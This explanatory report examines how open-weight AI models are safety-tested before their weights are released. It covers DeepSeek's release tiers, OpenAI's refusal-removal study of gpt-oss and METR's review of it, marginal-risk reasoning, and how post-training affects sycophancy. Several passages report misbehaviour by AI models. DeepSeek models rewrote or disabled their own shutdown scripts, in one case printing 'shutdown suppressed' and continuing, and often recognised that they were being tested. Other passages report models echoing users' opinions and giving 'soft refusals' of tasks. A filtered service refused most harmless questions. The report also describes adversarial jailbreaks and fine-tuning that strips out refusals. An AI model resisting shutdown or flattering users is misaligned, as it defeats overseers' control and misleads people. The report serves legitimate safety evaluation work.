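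The most widely reported result concerned shutdown. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, describes a simulated workspace containing a script that would switch the model off once the model finished its task. Without the guardrails DeepSeek adds around the model, V4 Pro rewrote such scripts to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases. In one case it changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and continued working. With the guardrails on, the rate was 12%.

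Because the model was the same in both conditions, the drop of 28 percentage points measures the effect of the guardrails. It estimates how much protection people lose on this test when they run a downloaded copy without guardrails. It does not measure a difference between open-weight and proprietary models, since a proprietary model might also do much worse without its guardrails. It also does not measure the effect of removing refusals, because the unguarded model still had all its safety training.

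The 40% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. Faisal notes that the public summary gives neither the number of cases nor the permissions the model had, and that in 80% of the unguarded runs the model showed signs of recognising a test. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual because it is being watched, or worse because it treats the situation as a game. Concordia itself urges caution in interpreting the shutdown results.

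Concordia also measured resistance to jailbreaks that attackers adapted to the model's replies. These lowered V4 Pro's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models in Concordia's tests. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that FAR.AI, an American research group, had found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in an earlier test.

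A provider's guardrails can also make a service less useful. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) used unsafe questions and harmless ones that look alarming to compare Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service with a copy of the official weights hosted by another company without a filter.

| Setting | Unsafe questions refused | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 98% | 70% |
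| Weights hosted elsewhere | 86.5% | 4% |

Moonshot's service refused 11.5 percentage points more of the unsafe questions than the other service, and 66 points more of the harmless ones. Most of the harmless questions got an empty reply, which suggests that a filter blocked them rather than the model itself refusing. The comparison is less well controlled than Concordia's because the model reasoned before answering only on Moonshot's service, which may explain some of the difference in refusals.

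People who run their own copies can sometimes replace part of what they lose. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, another Beijing safety group, tested a different DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) reports that it did so in 39% of tests when the prompt included only a warning that a shutdown was coming, and in 2% to 2.6% when the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown. A company running its own copy could add that instruction to its prompts at no cost.

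Such an instruction helps only people who want the model to be safe. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek now plans to test models without its service's guardrails before publishing their weights, if the models match or exceed the strongest open-weight ones in a dangerous area.

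## Testing the model with its refusals removed

To estimate the worst use of an open-weight model, a developer has to measure what the model can do once it stops refusing. Its refusal rate gives little information about this. Two open-weight models could each refuse 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon, even though one has almost no relevant information and the other could guide a novice through much of the work. An ordinary user would not notice this difference, but it would soon be clear to anyone who retrained both models to comply.

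The main method is adversarial fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a private copy of the model to comply with harmful requests, sometimes also trains it in the dangerous subject, and then tests its skill. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues define the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model with them removed. They measured it in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and found that it widens as models grow. This is to be expected, since a very small model has little dangerous ability even without its refusals.

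### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with its refusals removed before publishing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier reports on open-weight models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused. They tried to act as an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

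OpenAI first rewarded a copy of the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without lowering its score on a test of graduate-level science. It then trained further copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, to see whether either would reach the level OpenAI's safety framework calls "High". In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

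The biology copy took four written tests:

- long answers to questions about the stages of creating a biological threat;
- multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up in a laboratory or from colleagues;
- ProtocolQA, in which the model has to find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure;
- TroubleshootingBench, a similar test built on 52 unpublished procedures that scientists had used themselves.

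Papernotes' summary, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gives the values from the study's charts. The table shows them as percentages, with the expert scores that OpenAI used for comparison.

| Model | Threat questions | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before alteration | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
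| The same, with web browsing | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with browsing and biology training | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 68.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 74.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 76.8 | 67.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | about 20 | 80 | 54 | 36.4 |

When the researchers removed gpt-oss's refusals, its score on the threat questions rose from zero to 62.5%, because the model had already been able to answer but had refused. Its scores on the other three tests changed little at that step, because their questions look harmless and the model had seldom refused them.

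The fully altered copy of gpt-oss was clearly worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on both tests of laboratory mistakes. On tacit knowledge, the two scored within about a point of each other, with the altered copy ahead according to Wallace and colleagues but behind according to the chart values. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its internal safety group concluded that the altered copy was too.

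The altered copy was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but often by a small margin. Its lead over all three competing models was statistically significant only on TroubleshootingBench, where the unaltered gpt-oss already had a significant lead. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what open models could do.

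The comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. The researchers used jailbreaks to get past the other models' refusals, but didn't retrain those models or give them web browsing. Browsing alone raised gpt-oss's tacit-knowledge score by 8.4 points, while the extra biology training added only 0.3. With browsing, DeepSeek's model might have closed most of its 7-point gap.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, helped run four further tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about as well as o3, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, in a wider assessment that included testing by hand, still rated the altered model below o3 in reliability and depth.

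The study also casts some doubt on data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the text in several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but not in those used for its hosted model o4-mini. After the team removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability. The earlier finding that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss appears to be based on this comparison. But halving the text is a much milder step than the near-complete removal in *Deep Ignorance*, so the two results don't contradict each other.

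### Why the hacking copy barely improved

To test hacking ability, Wallace and colleagues used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a program to retrieve hidden text. They trained a copy of gpt-oss on 264 puzzles and kept professional-level ones for the final test. The copy scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the unaltered gpt-oss was within the margin of error. They also built five simulated computer networks that require a chain of steps to attack. No model, including o3, completed an attack on any of them without hints.

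The unaltered gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals could not reveal any hidden ability. Web browsing hardly helped either. The altered copy didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would risk detection long before then.

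### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR read an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an altered o4-mini, and then met OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI limited the review to improvements that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could make within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

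METR made 17 of the 22 outside recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. If that test was faulty, OpenAI could have misjudged how close its models were to the High threshold. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. OpenAI also added training on faulty laboratory procedures, described its imagined attacker more precisely, and separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of skill.

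OpenAI counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight, apparently because it considers one only partly addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for a High rating, and OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them.

Without the threshold, outsiders can't tell how close the altered gpt-oss came to it. On tacit knowledge, the model scored above 63%, the 80th percentile of individual experts with doctorates, but below the 80% that the experts' most common answers would earn. The test could be read differently depending on which of these scores counts as expert level.

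OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations and explained why. The first was to have the model choose the best of several attempts in every test, but OpenAI expected little gain from this. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that no other test gave the same information. The third was to check how far an open model could fill in the answers that hosted models refuse to give. OpenAI replied that it would learn little from the comparison because hosted models rarely refuse its test questions, which are mostly harmless.

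METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says that its conclusions did not change, but that at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study.

### The test of Inkling

Thinking Machines ran a simpler test before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. It trained copies of both models to comply with harmful requests, then put them through its tests on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company reports that the copies provided no new help with these tasks and were comparable to existing open-weight models.

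Thinking Machines published no scores for the compliant copies and did not name the models it compared them with in this test. It does not mention training the copies in biology or hacking, so its test probably corresponds to the early steps of OpenAI's. In the gpt-oss study, browsing and biology training together added 2 to 9 points after the refusals were removed. FAR.AI, an outside group, tested Inkling's knowledge of weapons and hacking, but Thinking Machines does not say whether FAR.AI received a compliant copy.

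Inkling accepts images and sound, which could make it more useful in a laboratory. OpenAI noted that gpt-oss, which handles only text, was less useful for work that depends on seeing an experiment. Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling's image and sound inputs would make harmful abilities easier to use, but it gives no separate result. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the same conclusion for the smaller model, also without figures.

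The company has therefore disclosed the right kind of test, but not the evidence readers need to judge it. Its conclusion is plausible because stronger open-weight models were already available. A developer releasing the strongest open-weight model yet could not use the same argument.

### Switching off filters is a weaker test

A test that only switches off a hosted model's filters leaves the trained refusals in place, so it doesn't measure how well the model could have answered the requests it refused. The unaltered gpt-oss weights scored zero on the threat questions even without a filter, so such a test would have made the model look incapable. On hacking, where gpt-oss did not refuse, a test that also removed the refusals would have given similar results.

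Google's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Concordia's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek's planned tests are all of this kind, so they cannot show what a modified copy could do. A phrase like "without safeguards" could describe either kind of test. Readers can tell them apart by looking for a statement that the developer retrained the model or otherwise suppressed its refusals. OpenAI calls such models "helpful-only", and Thinking Machines calls them "refusal-suppressed variants".

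### How a worst-case test can mislead

Weak elicitation, a poor attempt to bring out a model's abilities, produces low scores that can make the model look safer than it is. Even OpenAI, whose study aimed at the worst case, describes its hacking scores as probable "lower bounds". Its training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the team did not try restoring the documents it had filtered out of pretraining. It tried three other ways of improving the hacking results, but none added more than four points. To judge how thorough a study's elicitation was, a reader can look for the cost of the training, the alternatives the developer tried, and a chart showing whether scores were still rising when training stopped.

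Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) openly describes a less demanding test of an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters. Meta tested the model without adversarial fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But one expert can alter the model and share the copy with everyone else. The model solved 10 of 40 hacking puzzles, while the three open-weight models Meta compared it with solved between 7 and 11.

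Meta also noticed what it calls "soft refusals", in which gpt-oss gave general advice about a puzzle instead of trying to solve it. This may help explain why gpt-oss solved none of the hard puzzles. OpenAI had reported no refusals when it ran its own hacking tests on gpt-oss, so a count of outright refusals can miss this behaviour. Readers could spot it from example transcripts or a breakdown of failed attempts.

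Missing tools also lower the scores. Meta gave its models two basic ways of running commands and acknowledged that they might do better with richer software. Wallace and colleagues used simple browsing and command-line tools, although other researchers have had better results from systems that divide an attack among several agents. A report should list the tools the tester supplied. If the tester left out a search engine, specialist security software or a second model that reads images, and any competent user could have added it, the result is not a worst case.

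Benchmarks also measure harm only indirectly. Most of OpenAI's biology questions concern harmless laboratory work, and none of the tests measured whether a novice with the model got further than a novice without it. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that cannot find mistakes in a written procedure probably lacks something an attacker would need, while a model that finds them all may still be unable to help an untrained person handle living material. Readers can check whether the report includes a trial with people or only written questions, and whether it explains how each score relates to a step in causing harm.

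The tester usually has an interest in the outcome. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Meta each tested a model they wanted to release, and each found that releasing it would add little risk. They may all have been right, but a developer can choose the comparison models, the tests and when to stop training. Warning signs include unpublished thresholds, missing scores and outside reviewers who need the developer's permission to publish. Adversarial fine-tuning has the advantage that an independent group can repeat it with its own methods once the weights are public, and Dombrowski and colleagues published their toolkit for this purpose. However, a bad result at that stage comes too late to stop the release.

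Finally, these results go out of date. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, and their strength helped persuade it that gpt-oss would not advance the frontier in biology. In December 2026 Amazon (2026) compared its new open-weight model, Ergo, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and Inkling 2 Small, all more recent than any model in OpenAI's study. Stronger new models make an old model's contribution look smaller, but better tools and training methods can make the old model's weights more dangerous than when the developer tested them. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each adding little, could eventually bring open models to a High level. A test's date and comparison models show how old its conclusion is, and a developer that still relies on that conclusion should be able to point to a more recent test of the same weights.

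## Deciding whether to publish the weights

After testing a model, the developer has to decide whether the results are good enough to publish the weights. OpenAI judged gpt-oss against the "High" level in its own safety framework, which only OpenAI can change, and against what people could already do with competing open-weight models, which changes every few months. Thinking Machines, DeepSeek and Moonshot have since based their release decisions largely on comparisons with other models.

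### Marginal risk

Such comparisons try to estimate marginal risk, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk, because anyone can already find a video on the subject.

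Their framework has six steps. The list applies them to an invented gang that wants to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom.

1. Specify the threat. The gang has two competent programmers and would use the model to write exploits for unpatched flaws.
2. Estimate the risk without the open model. The gang can already buy attack tools or try to trick a hosted chatbot.
3. Examine existing defences. Hospitals install patches, keep backups and watch for intruders, some more diligently than others.
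4. Find evidence of the added risk. With the weights, the gang might get into more hospitals or spend less on each attack.
5. Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against. Software suppliers could use the same model to find flaws first, but that won't help a hospital that takes months to install a patch.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether the gang can afford the hardware to run the model.

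*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that the framework defines these steps but not exact criteria for the assessment. Two careful analysts could complete all six and still disagree about whether to publish.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Researchers had covered different steps under different assumptions, which helps explain why they disagreed sharply. Developers' tests have since supplied more evidence for the fourth step, though mostly by comparing models' scores. A higher score on an exploit-writing test doesn't measure how many more hospitals the gang would get into.

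The answer also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the gang could break into 10 hospitals a year with web search and older tools, 12 with some help from a well-guarded hosted model, 19 with the best model already available to download, and 20 with the new one. The new model's marginal risk is then 10, 8 or 1 hospitals a year, depending on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk against the first two baselines. Developers of open-weight models tend to use the third, which gives the smallest number whenever a strong open model already exists.

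### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of a risk policy under which it might withhold some of its model weights. It had earlier stated, in a description of its training methods, that it publicly released all of them under the permissive MIT licence. The summary had disappeared from its website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report that relied on copies saved by social media users. The reason for the removal is unclear, and the policy's terms may change.

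The policy covers four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks, especially large-scale ones;
- chemical and biological weapons, including whether a model makes any stage from design to use easier;
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception that sways large populations or powerful decision-makers;
- loss of control, in which an AI system departs from its intended goals and escapes human control.

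In each area, DeepSeek evaluates what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Those protections depend on how people access the model, so DeepSeek assesses its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately. ChinaTechNews reports that approval for the hosted service does not count as approval to publish the weights.

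Before publishing weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the filters used in its own service. 观察者网 reports that the company does this for every model it proposes to publish, but 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists the test only among the extra conditions for the middle tier.

The tiers measure a model against the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
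|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Complete a red-line analysis, apply safeguards strictly, test without guardrails, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the closed frontier | Show through a red-line analysis that a documented safety margin remains, and get the committee's approval |

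A red line marks a level of risk that a release must not reach. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which describes each risk by where the model runs, who poses the threat and which ability makes the harm possible. The analysis compares the risk that remains after safeguards with these lines. DeepSeek's risk estimates must also include severity, likelihood, uncertainty, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk.

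The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it sees a need. The committee approves L2 and L3 releases of weights, supervises the policy, and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents.

### An invented model in the tiers

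Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that is unremarkable in three areas and exceptionally good at hacking. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more dangerous ability.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Closed frontier | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 80 | 65 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 40 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
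| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 35 | 50 | L1 |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that DeepSeek classifies each area separately, so the new model is L3 for cyberattacks. A rule based on overall scores would have missed this, because the model's average is 51.25, slightly below the strongest open-weight model's 52.5.

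The three L1 results alone would allow DeepSeek to publish the weights after the usual assessment. But a developer can't publish a model's weights and hold back its cyber capabilities, so the decision depends on the cyber result. DeepSeek would have to consider a copy running on a criminal's machine without filters or monitoring. If the model could break into ordinary company networks unaided, it would be hard to argue that a comfortable margin remained.

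DeepSeek could still offer the model on its own service if the filters and monitoring there reduced the risk enough. For the weights, 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) lists options that include postponing publication, choosing another version of the model or removing the dangerous ability. If retraining brought the cyber score down to 70, the model would be L2, and the company would have to satisfy that tier's conditions, including a preference for safeguards that keep working after release. Leaving exploit-writing material out of the training data might help meet that preference, but a filter on DeepSeek's servers would do little to meet it. At a cyber score of 60, the model would be L1 in every area.

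Refusals could make the same model look weaker than it is. If it could solve 80 of 100 hacking tasks but refused 20 of those 80, it would score 60 and pass as L1. Removing the service's filters would not fix this, because the refusals come from the weights. DeepSeek evaluates ability and inclination separately, which might help its testers notice the problem, but published accounts of the policy do not mention retraining models to remove their refusals.

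### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model in stages, widening access gradually and learning from each stage before deciding whether to publish the weights. Thinking Machines describes a path that starts with limited access through a programming interface, moves to monitored public access and may end with open weights.

Hosted fine-tuning is riskier than only letting people send prompts, because retraining can weaken the model's refusals, but it is less risky than publishing the weights.

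The stages serve different people. Software companies with early access can find and patch flaws before attackers get the same model. Vetted defenders can fine-tune it for their work, as the winning team did in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Selected safety researchers can study the model's internals. A period of monitored public use may then show which kinds of misuse to expect once the controls are removed.

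Thinking Machines considers both how a model compares with others and how well society can defend itself. A model that is too dangerous to publish today might become safe enough after companies have patched the flaws it can find, even if no competitor has published a comparable model. The company's rule is to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step, which may be something less open than publishing the weights.

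The company has not yet specified what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to measure society's readiness or what should halt a release. Inkling was not a difficult test of the approach, because equally strong open-weight models were already available. Even so, the company said that finding a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous ability is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered how accessible and easy to customise Inkling was.

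Moonshot also puts its models on its own service before publishing the weights, but the interval is short. It released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI and CAISI. In its launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Kimi's website, Moonshot promised the weights within 12 days. That interval is long enough for a quick outside examination but too short for most organisations to improve their defences. TechInformed reports that the two government institutes ran only selected tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and that they based their overall estimate of its ability on a single benchmark.

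### Moonshot's limit on hacking ability

AsiaOne reported that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier" of cyber capability. Taken literally, this limit is loose, because if the frontier includes closed models, a developer could publish the weights of a model that matches the best closed one without extending the frontier. Such a model would be L3 under DeepSeek's policy.

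Outside tests suggest that K3.1 Pro stayed within the literal limit but still gave downloaders more hacking ability than they had before. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on new "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's model of June 2026, on three ranges and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest range, and Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's strongest model.

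By contrast, K3.1 Pro scored below an open-weight model from DeepSeek on Moonshot's own exploit-writing test. Under DeepSeek's policy, K3.1 Pro would probably be L1 for cyberattacks if judged by Moonshot's test, and probably L2 if judged by AISI's. The tests measure different skills, since writing one exploit takes less sustained work than moving through a whole network. A developer allowed to choose its own test can therefore influence its model's tier, even unintentionally.

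Other Chinese developers have faced similar decisions. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company had rewarded the model during training for finding security flaws, and the model also became unexpectedly good at exploiting them. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

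### The rising baseline

A rule that compares each new model with the best existing one permits more dangerous models as the best one improves. The hypothetical model above has a cyber score of 80 and is L3 on the day DeepSeek tests it. If the best closed model later scores 90, the hypothetical model becomes L2. If another company then publishes an open-weight model that scores 85, the hypothetical model becomes L1, even though it is no less dangerous to a hospital than before.

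Small increases in risk can add up in the same way. If each of ten releases lets the hypothetical gang break into one more hospital a year than the one before, every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of one hospital a year, even though the ten releases together have added ten. OpenAI's researchers gave a similar warning about a series of open-weight releases.

The baseline in hacking has risen quickly. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, no publicly evaluated model had solved any part of CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks, at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 could too by the summer. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in offensive hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Its later tests suggest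 that both groups have improved and the gap has stayed about the same.

If that gap persists, DeepSeek's L3 rule may mainly delay the release of weights. A model that matches the closed frontier today would probably have an open-weight equal from another company in about half a year, and could qualify as L1 soon afterwards. The delay is still useful because it gives software companies time to fix flaws. AISI treats the gap as advance notice of when anyone will be able to use an ability without a closed developer's protections.

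Developers have a good reply to the objection about the rising baseline. Withholding a model adds little safety if people can already download an equally capable one. The gang would use the other model, so refusing to publish would deprive hospitals and researchers of the new one but barely hinder the gang. Thinking Machines made a version of this argument for Inkling, adding that defenders were already dealing with models at least as strong as Inkling.

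The argument depends on the other model being equivalent. Two models with the same score may differ in what they cost to run, whether they can interpret a photograph of a laboratory bench and how easily people can retrain them. A closed model of the same strength is not equivalent either, since its developer can filter requests and ban users. The argument also can't justify the first release at a new level of danger, only those that follow. The first publisher's decision is especially important because, if that company misjudges the risk, everyone else will use its release as the baseline for their own.

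DeepSeek's policy partly solves this problem. L1 models are weaker than the best open-weight model, so publishing one does not raise the baseline. L2 and L3 releases can raise it, but DeepSeek must analyze them against red lines that do not depend on competitors' scores and record their cumulative contribution. However, if another company has already published a model that crosses a red line, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one at L1 without that analysis. This follows from the argument about equal models, but it lets the least cautious publisher loosen the rule for the others.

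Defences may also improve. In Kapoor and colleagues' framework, better patching or detection can reduce the risk a model adds even as models become more capable, but only if those defences exist. Thinking Machines acknowledges real uncertainty about whether open weights help defenders more than attackers, and comparing models alone doesn't resolve it, because people could use a strong model to patch systems or to break into large numbers of unpatched ones.

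### How much margin is enough, and who decides

For an L3 model, the decision to publish the weights depends on whether the safety margin is sufficient. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits to decide this. Two committees could therefore apply the same wording to the same results and reach opposite decisions. ChinaTechNews also reports that the company makes no commitment to publish its full analysis of the margin.

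Developers have reasons to rely on judgement rather than a numerical limit. No score on a hacking test corresponds reliably to a number of successful attacks, so a limit of, say, 70 could suggest more precision than the evidence supports. A developer might also train its model to stay just below the limit. But judgement is easier to trust when outsiders can examine it. OpenAI's reviewers also had difficulty doing this, because the company told them it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them.

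DeepSeek promises some disclosure. According to 程, each model card has to confirm that the company assessed the model, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results and give the reasons for the release. Outsiders could then at least compare those reasons with their own tests. They would have less to examine if DeepSeek decided not to publish, but wrongly withholding the weights is easier to correct because the company can publish them later.

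The policy also leaves DeepSeek to judge itself. The committee's regular members come from inside the company, including the product team, and outside experts attend only by invitation. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. This may protect testers from pressure by colleagues trying to meet a launch date, but both teams still work for a company that benefits from the launch. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will reliably keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

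Outside testing can reduce the problem. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro 0813 and could commission one for an L3 model before publishing it. Concordia also helped write the red lines that DeepSeek adopted, so a second assessor that did not help write them would be a stronger check. Test results are also more useful if they arrive before the weights are released. AISI's finding that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 was published on 8 December 2026, about five weeks after the date by which Moonshot had promised the weights.

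## What safety training does for trustworthiness downstream

Most organisations that build on a released model need it to do more than refuse harmful requests. Suppose a housing association wants a model to answer tenants' emails and book repairs. The model has to state tenancy rules correctly, treat tenants alike, and keep each tenant's arrears private from the others. The association will probably also fine-tune the model on past correspondence, and the developer's test results won't cover the fine-tuned version.

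### Preference training and other kinds of trust

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) was an early test of whether training a model on human preferences makes it more trustworthy all round. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common name for preference training.) The researchers started from four base models: three from the Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-7B. Their data, from Anthropic, held about 100,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. They first put each model through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, then trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another with direct preference optimisation.

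| Quality | What the model had to do | Average change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Recognise 983 described actions as wrong | 31% better |
| Toxicity | Continue sentences chosen to provoke offensive text | Almost none |
| Stereotyping | Say whether it agreed with 1,152 prejudiced statements | 150% worse |
| Truthfulness | Pick the true answer to 817 questions | 25% worse |
| Privacy | Keep personal details secret after the user asked it to | 12% more leaks |

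These are relative changes. The share of wrong actions that the models failed to recognise as wrong fell from 56.8% to about 39%, while their agreement with prejudiced statements rose from under 40% to over 80%.

Li and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because rewarding helpful replies also rewards agreement. That explanation casts some doubt on the one clear improvement, which was on the ethics test. The stereotyping test counted how often a model agreed with a prejudiced statement, while the ethics test asked whether actions were immoral, and all of them were. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would do worse on stereotyping and better on ethics.

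The models were small, and the preference data was general-purpose. The results show that preference training doesn't automatically improve truthfulness and discretion, though training aimed at those qualities might still work.

Supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training, caused most of the rise in stereotyping and most of the fall in truthfulness. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found something similar in newer models. They used OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B because the developers publish a copy of each model from every stage of training. Three tests measured whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, echoes the user's opinions, or flatters people who ask for personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference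 training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

Post-training as a whole had mixed effects that a single honesty score would hide. Between the base and final versions, all three models became less likely to abandon a correct answer, but they echoed the user's opinions more often, with the rate rising from about 72% to between 92% and 94%. The final models might therefore firmly correct a tenant who wrongly disputes a notice period, but side with a tenant who complains about a neighbour.

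### What happens when a model learns to reason

Many current models get further training to work through problems step by step. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary instruction-following versions. The reasoning models came from three kinds of training: supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, reinforcement learning that rewards good reasoning, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's output.

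| Measure, with neutral instructions | Ordinary model | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Moral questions refused | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

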